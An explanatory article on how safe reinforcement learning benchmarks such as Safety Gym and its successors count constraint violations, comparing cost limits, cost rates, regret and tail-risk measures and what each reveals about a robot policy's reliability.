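# Constraint-violation metrics in safe reinforcement learning and whether they measure reliability

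## Rewards, costs and constraints in Safety Gym

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents, such as a robot's control program, to do a task well while keeping unwanted behaviour rare. Researchers mostly compare their methods on simulated benchmarks such as Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. At every time step, its environments produce a reward for progress on the task and a separate cost for anything the agent does that the benchmark's designers have marked as unsafe. A good method yields agents that collect a lot of reward and little cost.

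Suppose a robot in such an environment runs for 1,000 steps, reaches one goal after another, and spends 20 of those steps inside areas it should avoid. That figure of 20 might measure the robot's safety (roughly, how little harm it does), its reliability, or both. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its required function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Which of these the figure measures depends a good deal on what the benchmark counts as unsafe and how much unsafe behavior the robot's designer was willing to accept.

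### Learning by trial and error

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, without being told which actions are right. At each step it observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, written π, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a fresh start to the end, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Training consists of running many episodes and adjusting the network so that actions which led to higher returns become more likely. The return varies between episodes because starting conditions vary and policies usually choose partly at random. The goal of training is therefore to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes the policy could produce.

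A reinforcement learning agent has to try actions before it knows whether they are good. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At first the arm may flail and could hit people working nearby. A barrier would solve the problem for one arm in one factory, but not for systems that operate under a wider range of conditions.

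Unsafe behavior during training usually does little harm in a simulator, where most training takes place. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), who introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected simulators to be inadequate for some problems, especially those involving people, and expected training to move into the real world as a result. They therefore wanted agents that stay safe while they learn, which is known as safe exploration. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, use the same environments but assume that training happens somewhere harmless, and are concerned only with how the finished policy behaves. A cost count taken during training therefore measures something different from one taken from the finished policy, even in the same environment.

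### A limit on cost

Nearly all of this work models the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, which optimizes one objective while keeping the others within bounds. Ray and colleagues proposed the CMDP as the standard model for safe exploration, and papers as recent as *SGPC* (2026) still start from it.

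In the form that Ray and colleagues used for their experiments, with reward r and cost c at each of 1,000 steps, the problem is to find the policy that

maximizes E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀₀]

subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀] ≤ d.

E stands for the expected value, the sum of the costs is the episodic cost, and d is the cost limit. A policy whose expected episodic cost exceeds d is ruled out, however much reward it earns. The best policy is the one that earns the most reward among those that remain. Textbook versions often give later steps less weight than earlier ones and allow several costs, each with its own limit.

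A designer could instead subtract the cost from the reward and train on the difference, r − λc, but the penalty weight λ must be fixed in advance and is hard to choose. OpenAI illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough compared with the fine, reckless driving is profitable. The designer presumably has some idea of a tolerable collision rate, but no formula converts that rate into the right fine before training.

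Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5 it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. A weight that works for one robot also doesn't carry over to another, because its effect depends on how much reward there is to outweigh. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports drastically different behaviour from the same weights on different simulated robots. The same paper notes that reward grows during training. A weight large enough for the end of training may therefore be so large at the start that the agent learns only to avoid cost.

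There is also a theoretical objection that some problems have no correct weight. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows this with an example that has two states, left and right, and only one step that matters. On the left, the agent can stay, which scores nothing, or move right, which earns 1 point of reward but loses 1 point on a second measure. An agent that starts on the right gets 1 point on both. The second measure must average at least 0. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, the best permitted policy moves right with probability 1/3, because the points it loses on the second measure by moving (3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4) exactly cancel the points it gains from starting on the right.

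Subtracting the second measure from the reward, with a weight λ, makes moving worth 1 − λ. If λ is below 1, the best policy always moves and breaks the constraint. If λ is above 1, it never moves and misses reward it could have earned. If λ is exactly 1, all policies score the same, so the weighted reward doesn't favor the one that moves a third of the time. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weight would solve this problem, but notes that a single weighted reward does come close when the limit is set near the extreme of what is achievable.

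In practice, the difficulty of guessing the penalty weight probably does more harm than the lack of a correct one. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone can check a stated limit and see when it has been relaxed, whereas lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences, and they concede that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data. Penalizing the agent only for cost above the limit is a possible compromise because it keeps the limit in the formula, but according to *CSPO* (2026), such penalties often need large or problem-specific weights and can make the agent overly cautious.

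Two kinds of algorithm for solving the constrained problem recur in this report. Lagrangian methods keep the penalty but adjust its weight during training, raising it while the average episodic cost is above the limit and lowering it while the average is below. At each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam et al.) considers policies close to the current one whose estimated cost is within the limit, and chooses the one with the highest estimated reward.

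### Robots, tasks and things to avoid

Each Safety Gym environment pairs one of three simulated robots with one of three tasks. Point, the simplest robot, moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels and has to coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls in each, so it must learn to walk before it can do anything else.

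In the Goal task, the robot moves to a marked circle, which reappears somewhere else when the robot arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted. In Push, it pushes a box into a marked circle. The robot gets a larger reward for success and small ones for getting closer, which make learning easier.

The environments contain several things the robot should avoid. Hazards are circles on the floor that incur a cost but offer no physical resistance. Vases are small blocks that represent fragile objects, which the robot should neither touch nor move. Pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are objects that move around quickly. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe.

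Each combination of robot and task has three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and is used to check that an agent can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some unsafe elements, and level 2 has many. This gives 27 environments, 18 of which have costs.

Most current work uses a successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The software that connected Safety Gym to its physics simulator lost support after 2021, and *Safety-Gymnasium* rebuilt the suite without it, keeping the original robots and tasks and adding new ones. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation page *Goal*, level 1 of that task has eight hazards and one vase in a square 3 units wide, and level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases in a square 4 units wide.

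Hitting the single vase at level 1 incurs no cost, but the same collision at level 2 has a cost of 1. Only a setting in the environment differs. An agent with zero cost at level 1 may still have hit the vase.

The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the agent needs some ability to generalize and cannot succeed by memorizing a route. But the new layouts come from the same random process as the old ones, and Ray and colleagues did not reserve a separate set for testing. Low cost across many layouts is therefore evidence about how the policy behaves in layouts of this kind, and the result may not carry over to an environment built differently.

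By default, the cost at each step is 1 if the agent has done anything unsafe and 0 if it has not. Users can configure the costs differently, and the environment also reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element, but the benchmark environments and the original experiments use this 0-or-1 cost. It does not reflect how serious the violations in a step are or how many occur, so brushing a vase costs 1, running into a gremlin costs 1, and doing both in the same step still costs 1. Because costs are counted per time step, an agent that takes 20 steps to cross one hazard gets the same total as an agent that clips 20 hazards for one step each.

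### Unsafe steps and limit violations

Safety Gym supplies the costs, but Ray and colleagues deliberately left the limit to the system's human designer. In their experiments they set d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which permits an average of one unsafe step in forty. The robot with 20 unsafe steps per episode is within this limit.

Under a cost limit of 25, an algorithm gets no credit for bringing the cost below 25. In the two simplest environments that Achiam and colleagues tried, their algorithm held the average cost almost exactly at the limit. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15 for a range of existing algorithms, the agents became correspondingly less safe on the easier tasks, without earning substantially more reward. A cost just under the limit may therefore reflect the limit the designer chose more than how safely the robot could have behaved.

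Wagner and colleagues go further and reject positive limits for safety-critical uses. They argue that a limit of 25 makes sense if cost represents something like battery drain or wear, but that no positive limit is acceptable if each unit represents a collision with a person. This seems right, but the argument depends on what the cost represents, and in Safety Gym the same cost of 1 represents everything from a toppled vase to a collision with a moving object.

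The limit also makes the phrase "constraint violation" ambiguous. It can mean an unsafe step, which is a single time step with positive cost, or a limit violation, which is an average episodic cost above d. The robot with 20 unsafe steps in every episode commits 20 violations per episode under the first meaning and none under the second. Published papers use both meanings. Achiam and colleagues say a policy violates a constraint when its expected cost is over the limit, while Wagner and colleagues count any step with a cost as a safety violation. Ray and colleagues use "constraint violation" only for the excess over the limit when they score algorithms, but they also endorse earlier studies that counted each entry into an undesired state.

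The two senses differ because a CMDP constrains only an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process that must stay below a maximum temperature. Under a CMDP, the process can still overheat on particular occasions, as long as the expected cost of overheating over many episodes stays under a threshold. Similarly, a single episode with a cost of 60 does not violate a limit of 25 if the average cost stays at or below 25. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that an expected-cost limit is weaker than requiring safety at every step, and that it also differs from requiring the agent to stay safe throughout with at least a stated probability, such as 99%.

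The phrase "no constraint violations" is unambiguous when the cost limit d is 0. Costs are never negative, so a policy can meet that limit only if its probability of taking an unsafe step is zero. At higher limits, a policy can be reported as having no constraint violations even if it takes unsafe steps in every episode.

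## How violations are counted, and what the first results showed

A cost limit settles whether a finished policy is acceptable. It leaves open how far an unacceptable policy misses, and how many unsafe steps the agent took while it was learning. Ray and colleagues therefore tracked three quantities during each training run:

- average episodic return: J_r = the average of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀₀) over the latest episodes
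- average episodic cost: J_c = the average of (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀) over the same episodes
- cost rate: ρ = all costs since training began ÷ all steps since training began

Return and episodic cost change as the policy changes, so their final values describe the finished policy. The cost rate covers the whole training run, including unsafe steps taken by early versions of the policy that nobody would use. Since each step in Safety Gym costs 0 or 1, the cost rate is the fraction of training steps that were unsafe.

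Multiplying the cost rate by 1,000 gives the average cost per episode over all of training, which can be compared with the limit. Suppose an agent trains for 10 million steps and incurs a total cost of 400,000. Its cost rate is 0.04, or 40 per episode, well over a limit of 25. The finished policy may still average only 20, because the early episodes had much higher costs than the late ones.

### Normalized violation and the ranking rule

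Environments differ in how much reward they offer and how much cost a careless robot runs up, so raw scores don't average sensibly across them. Ray and colleagues rescaled each measure using a reference agent, trained in the same environment by an algorithm that ignores costs. They divided return by the reference agent's return, and cost rate by its cost rate. For episodic cost they used only the part above the limit:

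normalized violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(ε, J_c of the reference agent − d)

The constant ε, set to 10⁻⁶, prevents division by zero. A policy within the limit scores 0, and one that exceeds the limit by as much as the reference agent does scores 1. With a limit of 25 and a reference agent at 60, a finished policy that averages 32 gets a score of (32 − 25)/(60 − 25) = 7/35 = 0.2. The policy that averages 20 gets a score of 0, even though its training included 400,000 unsafe steps.

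Under the ranking rule that Ray and colleagues used, any agent over the limit is worse than every agent within it, so the agent at 32 ranks below the agent at 20 even if it reaches twice as many goals. When two agents are within the limit and trained for equally long, one is better if it beats the other on return or cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, the rule doesn't rank them. The rule is severe near the limit, since an agent that averages 25.1 ranks below one that never moves and incurs no cost. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that other situations call for other comparisons.

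### The 2019 experiment

The first Safety Gym results compared five algorithms in the 18 environments that have costs, with d = 25. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) are general-purpose algorithms that keep each change to the policy small. Both ignored the costs, and PPO supplied the reference agents. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add an adjustable penalty for cost. The fifth algorithm was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. Each algorithm had three runs in each environment, which differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's chance events.

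The table gives end-of-training scores relative to PPO, first for all 18 environments and then for the six with the four-legged Doggo robot.

| Algorithm | Return (all) | Violation (all) | Cost rate (all) | Return (Doggo) | Violation (Doggo) | Cost rate (Doggo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 | 1.513 | 1.029 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.218 |
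| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.277 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.878 |

The cost rates here are ratios to PPO's, not fractions of steps. PPO-Lagrangian's 0.245 means its training runs had, on average, about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO's.

Both Lagrangian methods brought the final cost down almost to the limit but lost most of the reward in doing so. CPO kept 78% of PPO's return, but its excess cost over the limit was still 59% of PPO's. The ranking rule therefore places CPO below both Lagrangian methods, although it earned more than twice as much reward as either. The rule doesn't rank the two Lagrangian methods against each other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

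CPO's poor results contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced it. Ray and colleagues attributed them to approximation errors in CPO's updates and inferred that the new environments were harder than the old ones. They had also left out the 2017 version's learned predictor of failures. They tuned all the algorithms by hand and cautioned that the scores did not show the best each could do.

A method that holds its average cost at the limit will finish slightly above it in some runs and slightly below it in others. The formula gives the runs above a positive score and the runs below a zero, so the average is positive even if the method is on target. The small violation scores of the Lagrangian methods are therefore not evidence that they persistently exceed the limit. Ray and colleagues accordingly asked only for an average violation "within noise of zero".

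Averages over three runs can be noisy. For *CRAX*, a newer benchmark, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each and checked how quickly the uncertainty shrank with more seeds. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% of the mean in each direction, and the order of the methods was still unclear. With five, it extended 22%. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower than it was with all 20. The 2019 results come from different environments and average 54 runs per algorithm, so the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is probably real, but differences between algorithms in a single environment are less certain.

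### Low violation without the task

On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalized violation of 0.021 and a return of 0.0, so it stayed close to the cost limit but earned essentially no reward. It failed to learn to walk and avoid things at the same time. PPO learned to walk with Doggo and collected high returns, so the robot alone doesn't explain the failure. The constraint alone doesn't explain it either, since PPO-Lagrangian earned about a third of PPO's return with each of the simpler robots.

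With Point, the simplest robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.348 and a violation score of 0.054. A reader who saw only the violation scores or the cost rates (0.218 for Doggo and 0.278 for Point) would conclude that the algorithm did better with Doggo. A violation score is not enough to show that a system is reliable, because a reliable system has to perform its function, and a robot that accomplishes nothing can have an excellent violation score.

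PPO-Lagrangian's average return over all 18 environments was 0.24, which hides large differences between robots. Its return was 0.348 for Point, 0.373 for Car and 0.0 for Doggo. Return also fell with difficulty, from 0.354 at level 1 to 0.126 at level 2, while violation stayed near zero at both levels.

Later experiments partly confirm the Doggo result. Ji and colleagues found that in the level 1 Goal task with Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of PPO's reward at zero cost, and two other constrained algorithms earned no reward at zero cost. CPO did better, earning 30% of PPO's reward at half the cost limit. In another task, where Doggo must run in a circle without leaving a permitted region, PPO-Lagrangian earned 77% of PPO's reward at less than half the cost limit. Constrained algorithms can therefore train Doggo to walk, at least when the task doesn't also require navigating around scattered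 obstacles.

### Why the cost rate includes every cost

Ray and colleagues called their choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial". One alternative was the total cost, which is harder to interpret and makes a long run look worse than a short one. The cost rate corrects for length, but imperfectly, because a very long run can have a low rate even if its beginning was dangerous.

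Another option was to add up only the costs above the limit. They objected that equal sums of cost usually represent equal amounts of risk. If a collision is harmful, it is harmful whether it is the fifth in an episode or the thirtieth, and a measure that starts counting at 26 ignores most of the harm.

This is in some tension with their defense of limits elsewhere in the same paper. They preferred a limit to a trade-off between objectives because safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lower cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. If a cost works that way, as wear may, only the excess over the limit matters, but every unit matters when each is a separate harm, like a collision. Safety Gym's costs could represent either kind, so both ways of counting can be justified.

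Ray and colleagues did concede one defect in the cost rate. A run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady run, although the unstable run is clearly worse. Suppose one agent's cost averages 25 per episode throughout training, while another's alternates between equally long stretches at 0 and 50. Both have a cost rate of 0.025, exactly at the limit.

Theoretical work on constrained learning has a name for this problem. *Regret* is the running total of how far an algorithm falls short while it learns. For constraints, it comes in a weak and a strong form. If J_k is the expected cost of the policy used in episode k, then

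weak regret = the sum over all episodes of (J_k − d)

strong regret = the sum over all episodes of max(0, J_k − d).

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) points out that the weak form permits "error cancellations", in which an episode below the limit offsets one above it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) adds that an algorithm can have zero weak regret and still keep alternating between violating the constraint and being too cautious. In its example, a vehicle or drone should stay within a track, and being overcautious in one episode does not make up for crossing the boundary in the previous one.

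The cost rate has the same weakness. Multiplying it by the episode length and subtracting the limit d gives the average of (episodic cost − d) over training, which is weak regret per episode, apart from chance variation in the costs. In strong regret, episodes under the limit do not cancel those over it. If strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the violation must be small in most of them, but guarantees of this kind are harder to prove.

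### Measuring violation over the course of training

Two papers from 2026 offer practical measures of what the cost rate misses. Tomilin and colleagues use cumulative violation, which is the average of max(J_c − d, 0) over training, divided by d. A score of 0 means the average cost never exceeded the limit, and a score of 0.5 means the average overshoot was half the limit. The measure is essentially strong regret, rescaled so that scores can be compared across tasks and across runs of different lengths.

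The agent that alternates between 0 and 50 scores 0.5 on this measure, while the steady agent scores 0. But an agent that averages 37.5 throughout training also scores 0.5, even though it never complies. *CSPO* measures the time spent over the limit instead of the size of the excess. Its violation frequency is the share of training epochs whose average episodic cost is above the limit, where an epoch is a batch of 20,000 steps. Its time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit. Another measure, reward preservation, compares the return after a recovery with the return before it, to show whether the agent recovered by performing the task less well.

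| Average episodic cost in training | Cost rate | Cumulative violation | Violation frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 25 | 0.025 | 0 | 0% |
| Alternating between 0 and 50 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Steady at 37.5 | 0.0375 | 0.5 | 100% |

These measures show differences that don't appear in final scores. Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained algorithms in a task where a simulated humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit. All four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. One of the three, a penalty method called P3O, exceeded it by more than 100% on average. P3O also learned the fastest across all their level 1 tasks, so a reader who looked only at learning speed and final cost would probably choose the algorithm that most often had the worst violations during training.

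In *CSPO*'s experiments on the Goal task with the Point robot, the algorithm that the paper introduces, also called CSPO, finished with an average cost of 23.7 and PPO-Lagrangian with 22.0. Both are within the limit of 25, and PPO-Lagrangian looks slightly safer. During training, however, PPO-Lagrangian took 7.1 epochs on average to recover from a violation, or about 140 episodes, against 3.1 epochs for CSPO. It also had 112 violations per run against CSPO's 66. (These must be epochs over the limit, not separate lapses, since 112 lapses of seven epochs each would not fit into a run of 500 epochs.)

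An algorithm can recover from violations faster than another and still violate the limit more often. In the Button task with the same robot, CSPO recovered in 3.7 epochs and PPO-Lagrangian in 5.1, but CSPO spent 104 epochs over the limit and PPO-Lagrangian spent 83. Which algorithm is safer depends on whether long violations are worse than frequent ones.

The newer measures also have limitations. Violation frequency treats an epoch that averages 26 the same as one that averages 200. *CSPO* computes it only after the first 30% of training, which excludes the period when an inexperienced agent is likely to be most dangerous. That is reasonable for judging whether an algorithm has settled down, but not for judging whether it could learn safely in the real world, which was the purpose of the cost rate. Cumulative violation ignores everything below the limit, so Ray and colleagues' objection to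 counting only the excess applies to it in full. A paper on safe exploration would benefit from reporting both the cost rate and the newer measures, since they measure different things.

Ji and colleagues studied oscillation by sorting the costs seen during training into bands, from strongly safe to strongly unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training in both extreme bands than CPO, whose costs stayed closer to the limit. This is probably because Lagrangian methods respond late. The penalty weight rises only after the cost has been too high for a while, and by the time it takes full effect, the agent may need a smaller penalty. A variant that sets the weight using the size, history and trend of the cost above the limit spent less time in the strongly unsafe band. So although PPO-Lagrangian had one of the best violation scores in 2019, it is also one of the less steady algorithms during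 training.

### What the successors of Safety Gym report

Researchers now use several benchmarks descended from Safety Gym, with slightly different ways of reporting cost. In Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms across 54 environments. They report reward relative to PPO, as the Safety Gym paper did in 2019, but cost as a multiple of the limit. With a limit of 25, the policy that averages a cost of 32 scores 1.28 and the one that averages 20 scores 0.80.

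This improves on normalized violation in one respect, because the score doesn't depend on how badly a reference agent behaves. With a reference agent at 26 instead of 60, the policy at 32 would have a normalized violation of 7 instead of 0.2. With a reference agent at or below 25, the denominator would shrink to 10⁻⁶ and the score would be 7 million. In two of the level 1 tasks in CRAX, PPO does finish within the limit, even though it ignores costs.

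Ji and colleagues also compared their own implementations of several algorithms with earlier ones. On the level 1 Goal task with Point, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 1.50 times the limit in their code and 0.77 times the limit in OpenAI's, so whether it met the limit depended on the implementation. On the Button task with Car, another algorithm's cost was 1.21 times the limit in their version and 6.02 times the limit in the original. A published violation score therefore reflects the implementation and its settings at least as much as the algorithm.

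*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended the range of robots to arms, drones and two-legged walkers, and assembled 72 test suites. It set the target cost, d, to zero, which reduces normalized violation to the agent's cost divided by the reference agent's cost. The paper reports this ratio with TRPO as the reference. CPO and the Lagrangian methods had trouble reaching the target of zero violations. As with Doggo, Lagrangian methods kept costs low but earned much less reward on robots with many joints.

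An algorithm's normalized cost can improve even when its robot runs into more hazards, because the cost is measured relative to TRPO's. In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues replaced stationary hazards with "ghosts", hazards that move toward the robot, and found that most algorithms' normalized costs improved. They took this as a sign that the algorithms are resilient to harder constraints. But TRPO's own cost rose significantly with the ghosts, so an algorithm whose cost rose by a smaller proportion would also have a better ratio than before.

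CRAX runs its simulations on graphics processors, which makes long training and many repetitions practical. Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps, usually with ten seeds, and measured the finished policy's average cost over 128 episodes. They count the environments in which an algorithm keeps its cost below a limit of 25, and those in which it also earns the most reward among the algorithms within the limit. Across 24 combinations of task and difficulty, PPO-Lagrangian was within the limit in 96% but came first in only two. P3O was within the limit in 71% and came first in eight. Reporting both counts makes it easy to spot an overcautious algorithm, which was not easy with the 2019 violation scores alone.

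Other projects have changed the test conditions or the unit of counting. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, a suite that combines constraints with simulated disturbances to a robot's controls, sensor readings and physical properties. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses a violation rate that counts each episode with a violation once, however many unsafe steps the episode contains.

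## What an average cost leaves out

Two policies can have the same average cost and behave very differently. Suppose policy A takes 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000-step episode, while policy B takes none in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5%. B's average is also 25 (0.05 × 500), so both policies meet a cost limit of 25 and have a normalized violation of 0.

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) points out that a policy with no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of L in the rest meets a limit on average cost as long as 0.05L does not exceed that limit. With a limit of 25, L can be as high as 500. Rarer failures can be even worse, since a policy that is unsafe at all 1,000 steps in 2.5% of its episodes and safe in the rest also averages 25.

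Even a guarantee of "zero violation" may not exclude policy B. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes algorithms designed to satisfy the constraint in every training episode, but the constraint applies to the policy's expected cost. B's expected cost is exactly 25, so an algorithm could use B throughout training without a violation.

Which policy a user should prefer depends on how harm grows with cost. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, measure a policy's risk as the expected value of h(C), where C is the episodic cost and h is a function that the designer chooses. Four simple choices of h give three different answers for A and B:

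| How harm depends on episodic cost | h(C) | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unsafe step does equal harm | C | 25 | 25 |
| Harm grows with the square of the cost | C² | 625 | 12,500 |
| Harm begins above 100 unsafe steps | 1 if C > 100, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| One unsafe step does all the harm | 1 if C > 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

If each unsafe step breaks one cheap vase, the owner pays for 25 vases per episode on average and has little reason to prefer either policy. If the unsafe steps overheat a motor that can tolerate 100 of them, A never damages the motor and B damages it in 5% of episodes. But if a single unsafe step contaminates a sterile room, A ruins every episode and B ruins only 5% of them, so B is much better.

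Chemingui and colleagues call it "expectation myopia" when many safe episodes offset a few catastrophic ones in an average. The term fits when B's bad episodes are catastrophes, as in the motor example, but not in the sterile room, where the average hides how bad A is.

### Spread between episodes

The usual measure of bad episodes is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases. To estimate it for the worst 10% of episodes, one can run the policy for 100 episodes, sort their costs from lowest to highest as C₍₁₎, C₍₂₎, …, C₍₁₀₀₎, and average the last ten:

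CVaR₀.₁ ≈ (C₍₉₁₎ + C₍₉₂₎ + … + C₍₁₀₀₎) / 10

Policy A's average cost over its worst 10% of episodes is 25. In a typical hundred episodes, policy B's worst ten are five with a cost of 500 and five with a cost of 0, so their average is 250. The result depends on the fraction chosen, since B's average is 500 over the worst 5% of episodes and only 50 over the worst half.

Because costs are never negative, the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes cannot exceed ten times the overall mean. It reaches that maximum when all the cost falls in those episodes, as it does for B. An average cost of 2.5 or less therefore guarantees a CVaR₀.₁ of 25 or less, but an average of 25 guarantees only a CVaR₀.₁ of 250 or less.

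Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this tail for five standard algorithms. Three, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, were in the original Safety Gym comparison. SAC-Lagrangian adds the same kind of adjustable penalty as the first two to an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and FOCOPS, like CPO, limits how far each update can move the policy. Tetteh and Fleming ran each finished policy for 100 episodes with new layouts and called it tail-safe if its worst ten episodes had an average cost of 25 or less. The table gives their results for the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, averaged over three training runs (four for PPO-Lagrangian).

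| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

None of the five algorithms is tail-safe, but only CPO fits the paper's title, because its cost is within the limit on average and more than five times the limit in the tail. CPO also barely performs the task. The other four exceed the limit on average too, so reporting mean cost would be enough to show that they fail. Tetteh and Fleming tested fewer algorithms on level 2 of the same task and on the level 1 Button task. Mean costs there were between 51 and 87, and tail costs were between 246 and 455, or 9.8 to 18.2 times the limit.

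The level 1 Push task shows a hidden tail more clearly. OQ-SAC, an algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming adapted to control the tail, had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76. In both cases, nearly all the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes, as with policy B. Both policies had returns of about zero, so they were rarely unsafe but accomplished almost nothing.

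Tetteh and Fleming then asked whether stronger constraints would bring the tail down. They drew on 38 archived training runs, each with a single seed, that used four approaches:

- 13 runs trained a network to predict where the robot could still avoid a violation, and used its predictions to decide when to pursue reward.
- 4 runs let the agent observe how much of the cost limit remained in the episode, and replaced its reward with a penalty once it had used up the limit.
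- 12 runs used a Lagrangian penalty that responded to the tail of recent episodes instead of their average.
- 9 runs predicted a range of possible future costs for each action and penalized the upper end of that range.

All four approaches failed in the same way. As the penalties became stronger, the return fell towards zero, but the mean cost of the worst 10% stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 Goal policies given the full 100-episode evaluation was tail-safe, and the Button runs showed the same pattern. Each run used only one seed, so the results show little about any particular setting, but the same failure across four different approaches is fairly good evidence that the problem is hard in these environments.

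A robot that has stopped pursuing its task can still incur high costs. The navigation episodes with the highest costs accumulated violations over much of their length. One plausible explanation is that a robot with no incentive to move sometimes stops inside a hazard and stays there. Tetteh and Fleming themselves suggest that hazards may occupy places the robot needs to pass through, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

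The results were much better in four tasks where a simulated robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed in three of them and on four of five seeds in the fourth, where the other run had a tail cost of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains only the average, was also tail-safe on every seed in two of the four. No method was tail-safe in any of the four navigation tasks in the same comparison.

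Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe (a cost of at most 25) and high in return. In the HalfCheetah robot's running task, every OQ-SAC episode was safe, with a median return of 2,931. In the level 2 Goal task, safe episodes had almost no return. In the Button task, some safe episodes had high returns, but they were only 7% of the total.

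Part of this conclusion follows from the definition. If the worst ten episodes out of 100 have an average cost of 25 or less, at least one of them must have a cost of 25 or less, and so must the other 90 episodes. Any tail-safe policy therefore has at least 91 safe episodes in 100. The experiments add information about which tasks allow such episodes to earn a high return. But all the successes were in running tasks and all the failures were in navigation tasks, so the results don't show whether the type of task or the arrangement of its costs made the difference.

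A policy can keep most of its episodes within the cost limit and still have a high tail cost. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in the Goal task, using a single seed. The policy trained with two hazards kept 94% of its episodes within the limit but had a tail cost of 116, so the six episodes over the limit must have had an average cost of at least 177. The policy trained with one hazard had a tail cost of only 41, even though it kept fewer episodes (90%) within the limit.

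### How long a violation lasts

Episodic cost also doesn't distinguish one long violation from many short ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with two paths of an agent trying to get near the center of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. The paths have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is 8 in one and 3 in the other. They argue that the longer run is more harmful and that the agent learns less from it, because it can locate the boundary more precisely from brief crossings.

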